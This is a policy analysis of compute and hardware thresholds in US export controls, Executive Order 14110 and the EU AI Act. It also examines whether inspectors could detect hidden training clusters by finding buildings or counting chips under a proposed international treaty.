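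## Capacity limits in regulations

The US government has set a FLOP limit and a hardware limit side by side once, as the treaty drafts do, in Executive Order 14110, which used them only to decide who had to file reports. Its later hardware limits are part of export controls and are expressed in TPP or as a share of sales, so the size of training run they permit has to be calculated.

### Executive Order 14110

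President Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large AI models and computing clusters. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Owners had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither requirement applies today.

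By 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold equals about 101,000 H100s. The shortest run that reaches the FLOP threshold on such a cluster lasts

T = 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster's theoretical maximum capacity. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the capacity threshold would take 29 days to reach the training threshold. The order gave no calculation behind either number, and both applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

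If the cluster reports were meant to reveal everyone able to train a reportable model, the threshold was too high. The base case's 32,500 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 50,000 reach it in 59 days, but both clusters were below the threshold. Their owners had nothing to report until they planned a large run, and the government then depended on the developer to declare it.

Another part of the order asked the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Until the department defined these models, a model counted only if it met both thresholds, which meant that its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer who rented 50,000 H100s for two months could have passed the operations threshold without meeting the cluster threshold.

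The order also set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it didn't lower the cluster threshold to match. About 32 H100s can perform 10²³ operations in 90 days. A cluster large enough to be reportable could do so in 42 minutes at 40% utilisation.

The order also did not specify a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes 50,500 H100s if the owner counts dense 8-bit speed, but only 25,300 if the owner uses the 8-bit speed with sparsity from NVIDIA's product page.

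In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a regulation that would have turned these duties into quarterly reports. It kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and 10²⁰ operations per second, so the window stayed at 11.6 days, but it changed the definition of a cluster. The network had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second, and the machines no longer had to be in the same building. Owners would have calculated speed without sparsity, which removed one source of confusion, though they could still have disagreed about whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. BIS never issued a final version.

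### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to its official summary, the rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Eighteen places, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips fairly freely. Most other countries, apart from those under a US arms embargo, each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A company that met security conditions could become a National Validated End User, which gave it a separate, larger allowance in each country that grew to about 320,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2027.

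Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year needed no licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The White House described this limit as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Dividing the other limits by the H100's 15,832 TPP also gives the equivalent number of H100s. For the 18 favoured destinations, JD Supra reports that BIS had to receive the buyer's certificate before the first export if a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP.

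| Limit in the Diffusion rule | TPP | H100s | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order without a licence, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Shipment needing a certificate in advance | 253 million | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 59 days |
| National Validated End User, end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

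The time in the first row is for a customer who buys only once. The allowance renewed every year, so a customer who bought 1,700 H100s at the start of each year and ran them all would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP after about 2.6 years.

The rule did contain a training-compute threshold, but it applied to exports of model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporters needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The chip allocations did little to stop anyone abroad from training such a model. A country that put its whole allocation into one run could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, so BIS can't have intended the country limits to keep runs of that size out of reach.

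Critics of the rule objected mostly on trade grounds. NVIDIA said it would weaken American competitiveness, and Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reports that Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell had warned against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China. Supporters such as Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi replied that the Chinese Communist Party wanted the best GPUs for its military and for surveillance. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute added that China could smuggle or steal chips if the United States shared them too widely. The two sides disagreed about where chips would end up and who would sell them, which a calculation of training time would not have settled.

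The limits never took practical effect. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule on rented compute formally repealed the earlier rule and also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

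### The 2026 rule on rented compute

Export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that these rentals provide a fifth of China's AI compute. Among clusters suited to frontier training, it puts the share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100s.

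The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as an interim final rule, so it has been binding since 19 November 2026, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start date, to get a licence.

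National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, and ChinaTalk rounds this to 760. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They reach:

- 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days
- 10²⁵ FLOP in 385 days, just over a year
- 10²⁶ FLOP in 10.5 years

In five months, 758 chips could supply the 318 chip-years used to train DeepSeek-V3. The threshold therefore allows a training run of that size without a licence, but not one near today's frontier.

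BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from bypassing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", and its announcement mentions no training run or FLOP total. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes what the threshold is meant to catch as a "significant volume of computing power". At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year or 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days, so the threshold's match with either total is no evidence of how officials chose it.

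The figure is low if the aim is only to prevent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the most cautious earlier estimate for that limit, with a five-year window, was about 1,300 H100s. ChinaTalk's own model of Chinese frontier compute leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer because frontier training requires large clusters.

There are still two good arguments for a lower threshold. First, training methods improve. At the tenfold yearly rate suggested earlier for planning, a capability that now takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days would take only 758 after about 20 months. Second, ChinaTalk observes that the threshold is low enough to catch large inference deployments, and that a company needs compute to serve a model at scale even if it stole the weights or distilled them from a rival's model. At seven H100s per copy, 758 could run about 108 copies of a model the size of Beam. If BIS wants to limit that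 kind of use, it can't derive the right number of chips from a training-compute figure.

### What the threshold counts

A chip's TPP is based on its highest-scoring number format, so 12 million TPP allows less 16-bit training on the newest chips. The table shows how many chips are needed to exceed the threshold, and how long they would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak in each format.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
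|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 39 days | 19 days |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 38 days | 19 days |
| B300 | 60,000 | 201 | 58 days | 29 days |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 84 days | 19 days |

The B300 row uses Shilov's score. National Law Review gives the chip 54,000 TPP, which would raise the number of chips to 223. The Rubin score is calculated from the speeds NVIDIA lists. For 8-bit training, 86 Rubins provide about as much computing power as 758 H100s, but for 16-bit training they provide less than half as much.

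Before this rule, BIS used a rougher measure, advising exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which is thirteen times the new threshold and enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. A limit in megawatts also allows more compute as chips become more energy-efficient.

The rule adds up the access that a data centre gives to all its covered customers, so ten Chinese companies with 80 H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold. It also adds up access across "linked data centers", which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as sites that share computing resources or workloads. It doesn't add up everything that one customer rents, so a company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,500,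 which would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 months if they could work together efficiently. BIS might argue that a customer who uses the sites together for one training run has linked them, but each operator would see only its own share.

The exact threshold hardly matters for the largest rentals. Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and a lease of that size would exceed even a threshold ten times as high. BIS's choice of threshold has more effect on mid-sized customers and on how many operators an evader has to deal with.

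### Objections to the rented-compute rule

Lawyers have mostly questioned whether BIS may regulate rentals at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* repeats a Baker McKenzie lawyer's remark from August, before the rule appeared, that it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not enforce a regulation on remote access.

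BIS answers that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule does attach the licence to the supply or transfer of hardware, which BIS has traditionally regulated. BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered rentals where a covered company is the main user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites, so either may change.

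ChinaTalk supports the rule but has concerns about its gaps. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States have not been exported, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The rule also exempts compute used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that pick the next video in an app. BIS limits the exemption to systems that rank, filter or suggest and do not generate anything. But these systems use the same chips that train language models, so someone has to check how the chips are used. One expert quoted by ChinaTalk fears that a broad reading of the exemption would create a very large loophole.

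Diversion is also a problem, because Chinese companies already get capacity through intermediaries. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will delay the country's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much the rule will block accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. If that is right, BIS's decisions on licences and enforcement will matter more than whether the threshold is 12 million or 20 million TPP.

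### A cap that follows sales

In January 2026, BIS's final rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review applications for direct sales to China and Macau of chips such as the H200, which has the H100's speed and more memory. Among other conditions, the exporter must show that the combined TPP of its exports will not exceed 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

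A cap of this kind rises with American sales, so it does not correspond to any particular training run. If American customers bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, and at 40% utilisation those would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. Doubling American sales would cut that to three days. The cap can help the United States keep a lead in hardware, because China can buy at most half as many of these chips as American customers do. It does not protect against a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, because the permitted fleet grows regardless of what it could train.

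Demand is large enough for such caps to matter. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that China rents.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not limit hardware, so a company may own any number of accelerators without telling the AI Office. The office depends on the developer's notice, which the developer has two weeks to give. A company with more than about 21,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in less time than that.

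## Comparing the fleet figure with the chips inspectors can account for

The EU doesn't need to track hardware because it relies on developers to report themselves. A prohibition can't rely on self-reporting, so its fleet figure is useful only if inspectors would detect a fleet of that size. They can look for the building that houses it, or count the chips manufacturers have sold and trace where each one went.

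### Finding the building

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents as mostly detectable. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts, and the clearest sign of it is the cooling. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to stand out in satellite images.

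Cooling equipment quickly becomes less revealing as sites get smaller. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Electricity records likewise become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and at that level a data centre's electricity use also resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses.

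The evidence for a 10-megawatt threshold is weak. It comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites it was tested on. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The four misses could also be partly due to chance, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

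A high detection rate isn't enough if the classifier also raises many false alarms. If a country had a million candidate buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open-research analysis. They say it shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but leaves open whether smaller sites can be detected, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the 10,000 figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

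A site can also be detectable without anyone having found it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI's public map of data centres covers only about 15% of the world's AI compute because the project concentrated on the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some of those are ten times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable.

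Ten megawatts will also power more computation as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for 2028. Each 10 megawatts would then power about 23,000 H100-equivalents, up from 8,400. If inspectors still can't see sites below 10 megawatts in 2028, the largest fleet they could miss would be nearly three times as large.

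### Running the formula backwards

Solving the fleet formula for time shows how quickly an unnoticed site could complete a training run. The table assumes k = 1 and 40% utilisation. It ignores the difficulty of spreading a small run over very many chips, so the shortest times are theoretical.

| H100s | Power | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
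| 100 | 0.1 MW | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |

Suppose inspectors find every fleet above 10,000 H100s and none below. The largest training run they could miss is then about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the violator has 90 days, 1.2 × 10²⁶ with a year and 6 × 10²⁶ with five years. Searching for facilities could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP even if the violator has five years. It could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ only if the violator has to finish within about nine months. Over five years, 1,600 chips are enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors would miss a fleet that small.

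With successful concealment of 100,000 H100s, even the 10²⁷ limit would fail, since that fleet needs only 292 days.

Enforcing limits of 10²⁵ FLOP and below depends on tracking every chip. A site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months, and it would look much like a supermarket from above. A site that fits in a shipping container would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls verification practical partly because frontier development takes thousands of chips. That is true of frontier models, but a violator could break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with far fewer, which weakens the argument. However, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, inspections and whistleblowers, so the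 draft doesn't depend on spotting buildings.

Scher and Thiergart also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because many data centres may soon be able to work as one. For tracking to succeed, somebody has to know how many chips there are.

### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from Epoch AI, which estimates that the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners.

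The 20.2 million is almost certainly a number of H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips" and an Epoch AI overview also refers to roughly 20 million AI chips shipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share of computing power at just over 5%, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million (5.5%). The number of physical chips may be similar, since older chips count for less than one H100 and newer ones for more.

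For a particular chip model, the number of physical chips can differ greatly from the number of H100-equivalents. In a sales table from Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 147,645 A100s equal only 46,554 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need the physical count to check against serial numbers and the H100-equivalent count to compare with the fleet figure.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by their 8-bit speed, while the base case uses 16-bit speed. For chips sold up to 2025, the total would be about the same either way, because most of them gain about as much speed from 8-bit as the H100 does.

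The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner are enough for 138 base-case fleets of 32,500 each. Most of these chips are probably not hidden. The "other" group includes smaller companies that Epoch AI knows about, and Epoch AI didn't try to divide the Chinese total among individual buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which is still enough for about 31 base-case fleets.

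They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is too loose to be useful for a single site, because a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt. The figure also covers only chips with no known owner. A named company, or the government behind it, could break the agreement with chips that are on record, so inspectors would still need to check what a chip is doing after tracing it to its owner.

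### How complete the count would have to be

A base-case fleet is 0.16% of the 2025 stock, so to rule one out by counting alone, an authority would have to account for 99.84% of all H100-equivalents. To rule out the 1,600 chips that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in five years, it would have to account for 99.99%. The MIRI draft's cluster limit, 16 H100s, is less than a millionth of the stock.

Public estimates are much less precise than this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The difference between that and 20.2 million is 3.1 million, enough for 95 base-case fleets, though the two totals may not refer to the same date.

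Some chips are also being sold or moved between buildings at any given time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a post from Epoch AI, estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. It assumes that chips enter use three months after sale. An authority that inspected only working data centres would miss the other roughly 4 million.

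Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have retired. This hardly affects an estimate of world compute, but it would matter for a treaty. If 5% of chips fail permanently each year, as assumed earlier, owners of the 2025 stock would report about a million H100-equivalents lost every year. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips before removing them from the count.

Smuggling gives some idea of how well existing controls work. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, which carries significant uncertainty, that over 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite US export controls. That is one to three base-case fleets, depending on the mix of the two chips. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so they are presumably counted under another owner.

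According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs and production data suggest that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. That is twice the share that Chinese companies own in the other dataset. The two figures cover different periods, and chips in China needn't belong to Chinese companies. Still, a gap of five percentage points in the 2025 stock would be about a million H100-equivalents.

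The stock is also growing fast, so the same fleet becomes a smaller share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, in line with the recent trend, the stock will be about 54 million by the end of the year. A base-case fleet would then be 0.06% of the total. Broadcom alone shipped Google chips worth about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

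Governments could account for chips much better than Epoch AI can, because they could demand sales records and serial numbers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so governments could cover most of it by auditing those five. The last 1% would be much harder to account for, and 1% of the 2025 stock is enough for six base-case fleets at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

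If inspectors tracked every new chip, the number of unaccounted-for chips could not grow after the agreement began, so starting the agreement early would leave fewer old chips to find.

### A limit per site or per actor

Both the search for buildings and the count of chips are harder to interpret if chips at several sites can train one model. An authority could find every site with more than 10,000 H100s and still miss a fleet of that size spread across smaller sites.

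Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. Seven such sites would have 35,000 H100s, slightly more than the base-case fleet, and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 83 days at 40% utilisation. The 14% loss calculated earlier for sites that exchange data rarely would raise this to 97 days. Each site would draw only about 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few big data centres while such runs are legal, but secret runs under a ban to be more spread out. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

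If a rule allows n chips per site and an actor has m sites, the shortest run that reaches the limit takes

T = C / (m × n × R × U)

A limit per actor guarantees a minimum time because it caps m × n, but a limit per site does not, because it fixes n and leaves m open.

More sites give inspectors more chances to find one. If they had a 10% chance of finding each of seven sites, independently, they would have a 52% chance of finding at least one, and its records or staff might lead them to the others. But the chance of finding each site falls as the sites get smaller, so using more, smaller sites could raise or lower the overall chance of detection.

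A limit per actor is hard to apply because the authority must decide whose allowance each chip counts towards. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the chips they use. A cap on ownership would therefore restrict Microsoft and Amazon but barely restrict the companies that train the models. A cap on use would apply to the right companies, but the authority would have to combine rental records from every provider. Some data centres also have several owners, who might each claim that the chips count towards someone else's allowance.

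The MIRI draft addresses part of this problem by defining a cluster by location, bandwidth, joint use and memory. Location covers chips in the same building, even if they are not yet connected. Bandwidth covers chips in different buildings joined by fast links. Joint use is also necessary because sites can train together over slow links if they exchange data rarely. Memory matters because a few chips with large memories can hold a large model even if their combined speed is low.

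If joint use makes chips part of the same cluster, ten groups of 16 H100s that train one model together form a single cluster of 160, which the draft forbids outside a monitored facility. Their owner would be in breach from the first day of training, long before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would find joint use harder to establish than the other criteria. They can see that chips share a building and can measure a cable's capacity, but the evidence of joint use is mainly in records of what the chips have been doing, which inspectors have only for chips they have already found.
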